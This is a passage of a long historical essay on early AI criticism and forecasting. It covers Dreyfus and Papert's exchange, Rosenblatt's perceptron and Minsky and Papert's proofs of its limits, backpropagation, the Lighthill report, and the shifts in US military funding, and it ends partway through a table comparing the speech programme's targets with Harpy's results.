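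He accepted that brains obey the laws of physics, and therefore that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate one. In practice, he wrote, nobody knew the equations, and solving them would take far too long. He proposed that people and computers share the work in the meantime. He predicted that a chess player who picked out the interesting part of the board and left the counting to a machine would be a formidable opponent. Kasparov tried this kind of chess in 1998, and for some years afterwards such partnerships could beat the best programs.

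### The game of 1967 and Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play chess in 1967 against a program by Richard Greenblatt, also of MIT. The program won easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves, and its only comment was a phrase from Dreyfus's paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

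That defends the phrase but not the paper, which used weak chess programs as part of its evidence that a limit was near. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, argued that if Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, Dreyfus had put the limit in the wrong place. If it was not significant because it was no champion, Papert argued, the limit might lie above most people's ability, and it was no delusion to aim for ordinary human competence. But one win against an amateur did not support Simon's prediction, whose ten years ran out that November with no program near the championship.

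Papert's memo is as rude as the paper it answers, but it correctly identifies some plain mistakes. Dreyfus had claimed, for example, that checkers programs could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven. Twenty moves then give 7^20 sequences, about 80 quadrillion, and a computer that examined a million a second would need some 2,500 years. A program can look that far ahead only in rare, forced lines, which also occur in chess. Dreyfus's argument required the two games to differ in kind, but they differ only in how easy they are to search, with checkers the easier.

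Papert also objected that Dreyfus held programs to a standard that people don't meet, a mistake he called the "superhuman human" fallacy. Dreyfus had argued that no program could bet on horses as well as an intelligent person, because any fact might matter, even a horse's allergy to goldenrod. A program that tried to consider every such fact would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes lose to a person. But people also leave facts out, and sometimes lose to other people.

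The "unthinkable" fallacy was to call something impossible because one can't imagine how to do it. Papert answered the objection that word meanings depend on one another with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. The example showed only that mutual dependence doesn't prove a problem is impossible to solve. Papert knew that it didn't solve the problem of ambiguous language, which he called serious.

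Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade", without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

Papert's reply was weaker on whether AI had stalled. He complained, with reason, that Dreyfus relied on an anthology of early papers, and he listed newer programs that Dreyfus had ignored. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems stated in English. Thomas Evans's solved puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to which figure?" Adolfo Guzman's took a line drawing of a pile of blocks and worked out which surfaces belonged to the same object by combining clues that were ambiguous on their own. These programs are good evidence against the claim that programs can't use context. But they all solved small demonstration problems, and Dreyfus's complaint was that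 success on small problems did not carry over to larger ones.

Papert also defended Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of using a 1962 article about a program that found brilliant combinations to hide the failures of chess programs. Papert replied that the program was a set of rules for people to follow, and that Simon had stated its main restriction, that every move must give check, in four places. Four months after the article, Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves called the existing chess programs mediocre, and Dreyfus quoted them. Papert traced the celebrated proof about isosceles triangles to rules that Minsky had worked through by hand in 1956, before Gelernter's program existed. Simon had made a bad forecast, but the evidence that he misled anyone about his results is weak.

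Papert thought that a truly intelligent system would have to be large and contain a lot of knowledge, so the main obstacles would be finding enough money and skilled people. He mocked "romantic" researchers who hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected machines that organised themselves. He was right about size, but the romantics were closer on method, because the networks that now do what Dreyfus thought impossible start from random weights and adjust them in training.

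### Scoring Dreyfus in 2026

Dreyfus's diagnosis of 1960s programs was mostly right. Despite decades of effort, nobody wrote a set of explicit rules that could translate, converse or recognise faces as well as people do. His reasons were good too, especially where he used Newell and Simon's own reports to show that the programmers had done the clever part themselves.

Someone who answered "no" to every forecast of the time would also have been right for decades. Dreyfus did somewhat better, because he explained where programs would do well and where they would struggle. Chess is the biggest exception, because Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by counting out alternatives, which Dreyfus had considered insufficient.

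Dreyfus's claim that the harder tasks needed a different kind of computer has proved wrong. In 2026 digital computers translate, solve riddles, recognise faces in bad light, play Go better than anyone and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for more than a century. They also make mistakes that a child would not, particularly about pictures, but he had claimed more than that they would be imperfect.

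Muehlhauser offers a more charitable reading, in which Dreyfus used "digital computer" as loose shorthand for a digital computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. Most of the paper would hold up on that reading, but it is hard to reconcile with the passages where Dreyfus wrote that machines for non-formal tasks "could not be digital computers" and looked forward to "non-digital automata" in the long run.

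Dreyfus came close to the right answer when he wrote that a computer could understand language only if someone programmed it to learn about the world. He also noted in a table that people pick up non-formal skills from examples. But he dismissed the idea of a learning program because he thought learning a language already required the abilities that programs lacked. He had mistaken a real limit of the programs for a limit of computers. Neural networks trained on enough examples later acquired working substitutes for those abilities, without anyone having to list the cues for them.

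### Forty hours of reading

Muehlhauser tried to imagine whether a sponsor could have worked any of this out at the time. Before reading the 1965 paper, he expected to side against Dreyfus, because a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger seemed an unlikely guide to computers. After reading it, he judged the criticisms largely correct "for roughly the right reasons".

He then imagined himself as a research analyst for a major funder of the period, such as ARPA. After forty hours of reading, he thinks he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky, especially after 1965. Shannon's reputation, which was probably greater than Simon's or Minsky's, would have helped persuade him.

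Muehlhauser doubts his own answer, partly because of hindsight. He also might not have understood Dreyfus's arguments, or he might have found them convincing but assumed they contained a technical error because the experts were unimpressed. The loose wording could have put him off, or he might never have read the paper.

The figure of forty hours is a guess, and Muehlhauser's only real case is Pierce, who heard McCarthy and Minsky argue their case in person and was not persuaded. Pierce ran research at one of the best laboratories in the world, so his example probably overstates how well an ordinary analyst would have done. From 1968 an analyst might also have read Papert's memo, and would have had to notice that most of its corrections, even if sound, did not address the missed forecasts. Even then, Shannon's view would have given ARPA reason to doubt the optimists' dates, but no alternative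 date for a machine that could think.

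## 1958–1969: perceptrons and the proofs of their limits

Minsky and Papert defended symbolic programs against Dreyfus but were sceptical of neural networks. Unlike most critics of the period, they could prove much of their criticism, which was aimed at the perceptron that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo with money from the US Office of Naval Research.

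### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt's first machine, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors. Fixed, mostly random wiring connected them to 512 association units, each of which responded to a small group of sensors. The association units fed eight response units, which gave the answer. Only the weights on these last connections could change. Small motors adjusted them by turning variable resistors, and the machine filled a room (Olazaran 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*).

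A response unit outputs 1 if its incoming signals v, multiplied by their weights w, add up to more than the threshold θ, and otherwise 0:

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ > θ

In 1960 Rosenblatt published a rule for learning from mistakes. After each example, the trainer compares the output o with the correct answer t and changes every weight by

Δw = η(t − o)v

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the signals are 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The total is 0.3, so the unit outputs 0. If the correct answer is 1 and η is 0.2, the first and third weights rise to 0.4 and 0.3. The second stays the same because its signal was off. The same example now gives a total of 0.7, and the unit outputs 1. The rule can also adjust the threshold, by treating it as the weight of an extra input that is always on.

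Rosenblatt's convergence theorem shows that a perceptron trained repeatedly on the same examples will, after a finite number of corrections, find weights that classify them all correctly, if such weights exist. This holds whatever weights it starts from. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that he had not believed the theorem at first, and that he greatly admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that suitable weights exist, that training will be quick, or that the perceptron will classify new examples correctly.

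### What Rosenblatt claimed and what the newspapers printed

In the summer of 1958 Rosenblatt had neither this rule nor a finished machine, only a theory and some simulations on an IBM 704. Yet Rosenblatt (1958) announced in his laboratory's magazine that there would soon be a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". His own results were more modest. He calculated that a perceptron with 200 association units, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify about 85 per cent of new ones. The experimenter had to force the correct responses during training. Without that help, he wrote, this version would end up giving the same answer to everything.

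Rosenblatt (1958) was more careful in *The Perceptron*, his article for psychologists. He reported that a modified perceptron had learned in simulation to separate two dissimilar classes of figures without being corrected. But he thought that relationships, as in "Name the object left of the square", were generally too difficult for a perceptron and seemed to require a system "more advanced in principle".

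The Office of Naval Research presented the project to the press in Washington in July. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected its machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to the newspaper, Rosenblatt's own forecasts were narrower: later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and instant translation of speech was only one more step away, though a difficult one. The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

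At the press conference, the simulated perceptron correctly classified a square as being on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. The task was easy because a perceptron treats two images as similar if they activate many of the same sensors, and squares on the same side usually do. In 1962 Rosenblatt acknowledged that a simple perceptron trained on a square in one place would not recognise it in another if the two images had no sensors in common.

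He also complained that the newspapers behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". His complaint about the talk of consciousness was fair, but in 1959 he himself wrote of a machine "capable of having original ideas". Neither forecast that the Times attributed to him had a date.

### Exclusive-or

Some simple tasks are impossible for a single unit, however long it trains. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. To compute it, a unit has to satisfy four requirements:

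| First input | Second input | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first requires θ to be zero or more, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the fourth requirement, so no weights will work.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and weights of 1 for each input and −2 for the hidden unit. One input alone gives a total of 1, so the output unit fires. Both inputs together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it doesn't fire.

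Researchers knew this long before 1969. Olazaran notes that J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example in a 1961 review and pointed out that networks with several layers can compute any logical function. But nobody had a general method for training the layers in between. Rosenblatt's rule needs a correct answer for each unit it adjusts, and the training examples give correct answers only for the final output.

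### What Minsky and Papert proved

The exclusive-or proof doesn't apply to a whole perceptron, because a single association unit can receive both inputs. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the picture one association unit has to receive input from. They defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of sensors connected to any one association unit. The Mark 1's order was at most 40.

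Their result on parity, the question of whether the number of lit sensors is odd or even, is the starkest. At least one association unit must be connected to every sensor. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose there are n sensors and no association unit sees more than k of them. Take the total that reaches the response unit and average it over all pictures with m lit sensors.
2. This average is a polynomial in m with no power higher than k.
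3. The average must be above the threshold whenever m is odd and no higher than the threshold whenever m is even. It therefore has to cross the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n.
4. A polynomial needs a power of at least n to do that, so k can't be smaller than n.

A perceptron that saw the whole picture in one unit would have lost the advantage of combining many small, simple observations.

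Connectedness, the question of whether the lit sensors form a single piece, is less extreme, but the order it requires still grows without limit as the grid gets larger. On a 100 by 100 grid, some association units would need input from many hundreds of sensors. Minsky and Papert also considered perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small patch. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either end joins them but changing both ends leaves two pieces. No association unit covers both ends, so if changing one end adds a to the original total s and changing the other adds b, changing both adds a + b. A correct perceptron must therefore satisfy s ≤ θ, s + a > θ, s + b > θ and s + a + b ≤ θ. The first two make a positive, so s + a + b is larger than s + b, which is already above θ. This contradicts the last requirement, as in exclusive-or.

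An ordinary computer program can easily test connectedness by starting at one lit point, marking every lit point it can reach through neighbours, and checking whether any are left. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. That was a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it didn't help a sponsor who wanted a machine to analyse pictures.

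The theorems cover networks with one layer of adjustable weights, no feedback loops, and association units that each see a limited number of sensors or a limited area. They don't cover networks with several adjustable layers, which can find the parity of 400 sensors by using small exclusive-or networks to combine the sensors in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on.

Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to these larger networks was "sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and acknowledged that someone might still discover a powerful learning theorem.

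### Whether the book ended the research

Minsky later said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". The dates don't fit his account well, because Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that the field had been in serious trouble since about 1965.

He identifies three main projects. Rosenblatt led one, funded mainly, and perhaps entirely, by the Office of Naval Research. Bernard Widrow led another at Stanford University, and Charles Rosen led the third at the Stanford Research Institute, where the US Army paid for the work from 1960 to January 1966. The total number of laboratories is uncertain. Minsky and Papert wrote of "perhaps as many as a hundred groups, large and small", while Minsky said in an interview that there were maybe thousands of projects. Both figures are estimates by opponents of the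 field.

Two of the three main projects had ended before the book came out. Widrow's group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers, and by about 1966 had turned to filters and antennas. Its learning rule succeeded there, and engineers later used it in telephone modems. Rosen's group ran out of money and ideas at about the same time. It hired Bertram Raphael, a student of Minsky's, to teach it symbolic programming, and then won ARPA money for the robot Shakey.

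Rosenblatt continued his work, but with less support. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, remembered grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year that "melted like summer snow". O'Brien blamed a new requirement that military-funded research have military uses. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Olazaran could not establish when the main cut came. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in 1971.

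The book can't have caused a decline that began four years before it appeared, but its arguments may have contributed. Minsky had published some of them in 1961, debated Rosenblatt at conferences and consulted for Rosen's group. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert wrote that he was not a neutral observer. In passages Olazaran quotes, he admitted to "some hostility" and said that part of the drive behind the book came from seeing money wasted on perceptrons.

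In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that *Perceptrons* was the final push in a controversy that was already going against neural networks. He attributes the usual reading of the book, as proof that the whole approach had to be abandoned, to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own money and authority. This explains well why people read so much into theorems about one layer. It explains the original decline less convincingly, because his own interviews show that all three groups were stuck on the same technical problem. The method had already stalled, and the researchers who knew it best were the first to be disappointed.

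### How backpropagation trains several layers

Backpropagation solves the problem of training hidden units by calculating how much each one contributed to the final error. This requires units that respond gradually, along an S-shaped curve, instead of jumping from 0 to 1. A slight change in any weight then changes the output slightly, and calculus gives the size of the effect.

Suppose a network outputs 0.6 when the correct answer is 1. One of its hidden units outputs 0.5 and is connected to the output unit by a weight of −3.

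1. The output is 0.4 too low. At 0.6 the usual curve has a slope of 0.24, so the output unit's error signal is 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096. It is positive, so the unit's total should rise.
2. Passing this signal back through the connection gives −3 × 0.096 = −0.288. The hidden unit should fire less, because it is holding the output down.
3. At 0.5 the curve has a slope of 0.25, so the hidden unit's own error signal is −0.288 × 0.25 = −0.072.
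4. Each weight changes by the step size, times the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the signal it carries. With a step size of 1, a weight that brings the hidden unit a signal of 1 falls by 0.072.

The same calculation can continue back through any number of layers. It generalises the rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published in 1960, which already measured the error before the threshold turned the total into a yes or no.

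Paul Werbos described the approach in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed. Interest revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way could learn useful features in their hidden layers. By 1996, according to Communications of the ACM, a textbook ranked neural networks among the three main approaches to AI. Large-scale success came in 2012, when a network with about 60 million adjustable parameters won by a wide margin in a contest to identify objects in photographs.

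### Scoring the pessimism

Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true of the networks they describe, but their forecast about networks with several layers was wrong. They had been waiting for a theorem like Rosenblatt's that would guarantee learning in those networks. Backpropagation came with no such general guarantee, and it can settle on poor weights, but in practice it usually finds good enough ones.

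Their forecast had no date, so it is hard to score over a shorter period. If they had said that nobody would train large multilayer networks in the 1970s, they would have been right. However, this kind of pessimism can be partly self-fulfilling if it discourages the people who might have refuted it.

Rosenblatt's reported forecasts came true, since neural networks now recognise faces and translate speech. But these networks have many adjustable layers, and speech translation, which he reportedly thought was one difficult step away, took more than half a century.

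### What a hopeful forecaster could have known in 1969

There was some evidence for optimism about networks with several layers. They could represent any logical function, Widrow had reported successful experiments with a very small one, and researchers abroad were beginning to propose methods for training larger ones. *Historical Context and Timeline* lists a technique that Ivakhnenko and Lapa published in 1965 for training networks one layer at a time, and a 1967 proposal by Shun'ichi Amari to train several layers by following the slope of the error. Amari's proposal appeared in English in an American engineering journal but attracted little attention in the West. A well-informed forecaster could have seen a good chance of a practical training method within twenty years.

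The computers of 1969 were far too slow for anything like the success of 2012. Training the 2012 network took roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. One of the fastest computers of 1969, at about ten million operations a second, would have needed more than 1,500 years to do them. The network also learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and no such collection existed in 1969.

In 1989 a group at Bell Laboratories trained a network with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters to read handwritten postcode digits, using about 7,300 examples and three days on a workstation. The fastest machines of 1969 could have done the same calculation, though they cost millions of dollars and few people would have got three days on one. The main thing missing was the method. Someone in 1969 could therefore have defended a forecast that machines would read digits by the 1980s, but not a date for human-level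 AI.

In 1970, Block wrote that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". He was right, but he gave sponsors no date or interim result to check. Denicoff had heard similar appeals from many researchers whose money was running out: "one more year, I would have done it, just one more million dollars".

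## 1969–1980: the funding cuts, the Lighthill report and the size of the field

By 1969 machine translation and perceptrons had lost most of their American funding, but the large symbolic AI laboratories had not. In the next decade some of those laboratories lost funding too, and popular histories call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter. Their accounts of it usually begin in Britain with the Lighthill report, written by a mathematician who had never worked on AI.

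### Why the Science Research Council wanted a report

Britain's most important AI group was at the University of Edinburgh, under Donald Michie. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, had helped set it up. By the early 1970s the council was worried about a lack of results. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, also describes quarrels inside the group. The psychologist Richard Gregory left in 1970, and his colleagues disagreed about who should take over his administrative work and who could use the computers. The university considered moving another senior member, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, to a separate department. British researchers were also asking for an expensive American computer, the PDP-10, because American laboratories wrote their software for it.

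Brian Flowers, who headed the Council, asked Sir James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was an expert on fluid flow who held Isaac Newton's old chair at Cambridge. He finished the survey in July 1972 and called it the "highly personal view" of a lay person who had spent two months on the subject. The Council published it early in 1973 with four replies, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

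Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used the private papers of Lighthill and Michie to examine how independent the survey was, and concludes that the Council steered it from the start. Haigh goes further in *Communications of the ACM*, writing that the Council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing Michie's funding. In a 1982 letter that Agar cites, Lighthill wrote that his report had allowed Edinburgh to continue its main AI work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". This fits Haigh's claim, but Lighthill was describing the result ten years later, which doesn't prove what the Council wanted in 1971.

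Agar also traces the report to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory. According to an obituary that Agar cites, he delayed his most famous paper, on the noise made by moving air, for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Anyone at the Council who knew this history could have guessed that he would be skeptical of research into intelligence for its own sake.

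### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill divided AI into three categories according to what researchers were trying to achieve.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Progress, in Lighthill's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replace people at particular tasks | Reading print, recognising speech, working out chemical structures | Respectable, but less than people had hoped |
| B: building robots, the "bridge" | Mimic human abilities and so help A and C | Machines with a camera and a hand, chess programs, programs that move imaginary blocks | Slow and discouraging |
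| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | Explain how brains work | Models of vision, memory and language | Respectable, but less than people had hoped |

His case against B had four steps:

1. A and C have clear but different aims. Automation is closer to engineering, and the study of the brain is closer to biology, than either is to the other.
2. AI is therefore a single field only if something worthwhile connects the two, and B is the only candidate.
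3. Work in B has no practical use of its own, so its value lies in what it contributes to A and C.
4. After 25 years it had contributed too little, and its own results were poor.

Lighthill's claim that B has no practical use is the weak step in his argument, because his definitions made it true however well the research went. He defined a robot as a device that mimics human abilities without trying to replace people at anything useful, so he would count a robot that became useful under A. He expected this to happen with robots that assemble products.

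He also speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

### General programs and the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on a failure to recognise the combinatorial explosion, which he thought affected stored knowledge as well as moves in a game. As a program's store of facts grows, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster. For example, 100 facts form about 75 million groups of five, while 1,000 form about 8 trillion. A program that works well with a small store may therefore be useless with a large one.

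According to Lighthill, programs escaped this problem only when their programmers put in detailed knowledge of one subject. His best example was Dendral, a program that worked out the likely structures of a molecule from measurements of its fragments. It succeeded because its builders had studied how chemical structures affect those measurements. General-purpose programs that tried to prove theorems from axioms alone had failed. Chess programs played about as well as an experienced amateur at an English county club, and he mostly credited the people who wrote their scoring formulas.

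A program by Terry Winograd of MIT seemed to be a counterexample. It held a typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, carried out commands, and responded to ambiguous ones with clarifying questions. In a postscript, Lighthill admired the work but pointed out that a large computer with very sophisticated software could only just converse, slowly, about a table of blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject.

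Lighthill's argument was a good reading of the evidence available in 1972. Winograd's program handled a small demonstration problem of the kind that had misled people before. Lighthill didn't mention Cook's and Karp's new results on hard problems, which could have strengthened his argument. But he could not show that every method of using knowledge would meet the same limit, as Sutherland pointed out in his reply. Nobody could yet know how far good rules of thumb would reduce the search, or how soon.

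### Lighthill and the forecasters

Lighthill wrote that people had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with hopes that were "very far from having been realised in 1972". He raised this because respected scientists were still sending him similar predictions. Some thought that an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. Most of the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were more cautious, expecting machines to take about fifty years or longer to reach adult human intelligence.

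Sutherland objected that failed forecasts are irrelevant to the merit of what researchers have achieved. He was right about merit, because a program that interprets pictures is no worse if somebody once promised a better one. But a council that funds research partly to get the promised machine should consider how accurate its forecasters have been.

Lighthill's own predictions were mostly accurate. He shared the view that nobody would build a highly general system able to learn and use a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and nobody did. He advised against starting work in the 1970s on computers that would teach by conversing with pupils, and such programs did not become practical for decades. He was too pessimistic about computers reading handwriting, which he thought "completely out of reach". Neural networks were reading handwritten digits by 1989.

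He also predicted that AI would break up within 25 years, as each part joined the field that used it. Specialists in vision, speech and robotics did form their own communities, but AI survived as a subject, and since 2012 neural networks have reunited much of it. He predicted too that category B would lose prestige and then money, but it is hard to credit him with forecasting this because his report helped to cause it.

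### The replies

Two of the four people whose replies the Council printed largely agreed with Lighthill. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed collection of activities. He thought it would be disastrous either to stop supporting all of them or to give them privileged access to money. Longuet-Higgins, who worked in Michie's department, thought AI was valuable mainly for what it revealed about human thought, and proposed the name "cognitive science" for such work. He wanted to give more attention to theories of thinking and less to the wiring of the brain than Lighthill did.

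Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, which looks for general principles of intelligent behaviour and needs no further justification. He also gave a scientific reason for building robots. A programmer who types in a neat description of a scene has already done much of the work of seeing. Researchers discovered how messy real images are, and how much processing they need, only when they connected cameras to their programs.

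But Sutherland, Edinburgh's strongest defender, also conceded that much British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million, because Britain had too few first-class researchers. The Council could have used his reply as a reason not to spend more at Edinburgh. He wanted it to send young people to America, buy a PDP-10 and support good individuals for five to seven years.

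Michie, who had the most to lose, compared experimental robots to wind tunnels. Wind tunnels help to test aerodynamics, and it is this theory that connects the design of aircraft with the study of birds. He thought AI was looking for an equivalent theory of intelligence. He complained that Lighthill had not asked leading American researchers for their opinions, and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robot work. In 1973 Michie's group showed that its robot, Freddy, could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, which was a step towards the factory robots that Lighthill approved of.

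Agar found the dispute over categories ironic, because Michie had drawn almost the same map in 1964, in a survey of British computing for the same council. His map showed automation at one end and the study of the brain at the other, with a bridge between them marked by a question mark.

McCarthy, of Stanford, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific activity. He described this as the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. Looking ahead seems necessary in chess, for example, whether the player is made of nerve cells or transistors.

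McCarthy also answered Lighthill's unfavourable comparison of AI with an automatic landing system built with ordinary control engineering. The British authorities had accepted that the system would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy agreed that no one should use AI for that job, because radio signals give the aircraft's exact position and the runway is clear. But an aircraft landing on an unprepared dirt strip would have to find it by sight, tell it from a road and avoid any cows. Driving a car in ordinary traffic would be even harder, and McCarthy admitted that AI was nowhere near ready for it.

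McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He was right, but researchers can know about a problem without allowing for it in their forecasts. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general methods for proving theorems. He also wrote that the inventors of two general schemes, one of them the General Problem Solver, had published predictions that would have come true only if the schemes had worked as well as they believed.

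McCarthy also complained that many AI papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. He judged AI only moderately successful, progressing faster than most social sciences but slower than many physical sciences. He was still too optimistic about chess, and lost a £250 bet that programs would be good enough by 1978 to beat the chess master David Levy. Levy beat the best program that year, though it won one game.

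### The televised debate

In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, in which Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Michie, McCarthy and Gregory opposed him.

McCarthy (1990) remembered an exchange that the BBC left out. He had pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Turbulence was Lighthill's own subject, so McCarthy expected him to agree that a difficult science deserves patience. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy thought viewers should have heard this because it would have shown them how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. McCarthy was relying on memory seventeen years later and put the debate in the wrong year, but his story fits the belief that Agar found in Lighthill's papers.

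### What Britain lost

Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the report, but he gives no figures. A historical note published with the Lighthill papers describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among senior academics and at the Council that lasted almost a decade, though it also states that research continued. The next major British programme followed a review in September 1982.

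American researchers tried to prevent the damage. Agar cites a letter to Flowers in May 1973 from Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten others, and another in June from Charles Rosen, who had led one of the main neural network groups. The letters did not save Michie's position. In 1974 Edinburgh reorganised its AI work and gave him a small research unit of his own, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Lighthill maintained in 1982 that AI at Edinburgh had flourished as a result. He was defending his own report, but AI clearly survived at Edinburgh, though its ambitious robotics suffered more than the rest.

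### The Mansfield Amendment

American AI depended on military funding, and during the Vietnam War Congress began to question how much university research the military should pay for. Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment became section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (U.S. Congress, 1969), which took effect on 19 November. It barred the Defense Department from spending that year's research money on any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

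Congress relaxed the rule less than a year later. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441*, of 7 October 1970, required only that a project have "a potential relationship" to a military function, and the Secretary of Defense could decide whether it had one. Congress also declared that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, should provide a larger share of the government's support for basic science.

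The law's date affects which cuts it could have caused. Congress passed the strict wording in 1969 and applied it to the whole military research budget of about $7.2 billion, not to ARPA in particular. Haigh instead dates the legislation to 1973 and describes it as a ban on ARPA funding for work not directly related to military needs. He connects it with the agency's change of name to DARPA, which happened in March 1972.

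The amendment does not seem to have been enough to end basic AI research, because its effects should have appeared around 1970 and ARPA was still funding the field after that. In December 1970, Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, asked for more money from ARPA, which was already supporting their laboratory. A year later, ARPA had started its speech programme. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, finds that the directors of ARPA's computing office made sure AI had the support it needed "well into the 1970s".

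The amendment probably mattered more through its effect on officials. Someone now had to argue that each AI program had a potential military use, although that was easy to do for almost any program.

### ARPA starts asking questions

Roland describes a small office that, in the 1960s, often approved proposals within weeks. Its directors came from the circle of researchers it funded and usually returned to that circle afterwards. Allen Newell recalled that once Carnegie had a grant, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

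This system had successes, including the network that became the internet, but it was weak because it relied on the trust of a few officials. When a new director asked what the money had bought, a laboratory that had never promised a particular result could not point to a contract it had fulfilled.

According to the National Research Council, ARPA moved over time from basic research at a few centres to applied military work at many more. The Stanford Research Institute was affected early. Its robot Shakey had led to lasting advances in planning and computer vision, but the project was still criticised when the agency's expectations changed, and it ended in 1972.

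The pressure increased under George Heilmeier, an engineer who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. He expected the researchers on every project to explain what they were trying to do, who would care, how much it would cost and how to check their progress. He wanted AI researchers to work on military jobs such as transcribing Morse code and interpreting sonar signals.

These were reasonable questions, and answers to them in 1960 would have given sponsors some of the short-range forecasts they lacked. But a good basic research project might be unable to answer them. Winograd, for example, could have said what his program would do with blocks, but not which military task it would eventually help with.

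### Speech: a target met and a programme closed

The Speech Understanding Research programme was unusual because it already had detailed targets, which a group led by Newell had set in 1971. The programme aimed for a computer that would respond correctly to complete spoken sentences, even if it missed some of the words. In 1977 Dennis Klatt of MIT compared the targets with the performance of Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy had built at Carnegie Mellon.

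| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, willing to cooperate | Three men and two women |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 practice sentences |
| Sentences misunderstood | Fewer than 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Computation per second of speech | A few seconds on a machine doing 100 million instructions a second | About 28 million instructions |

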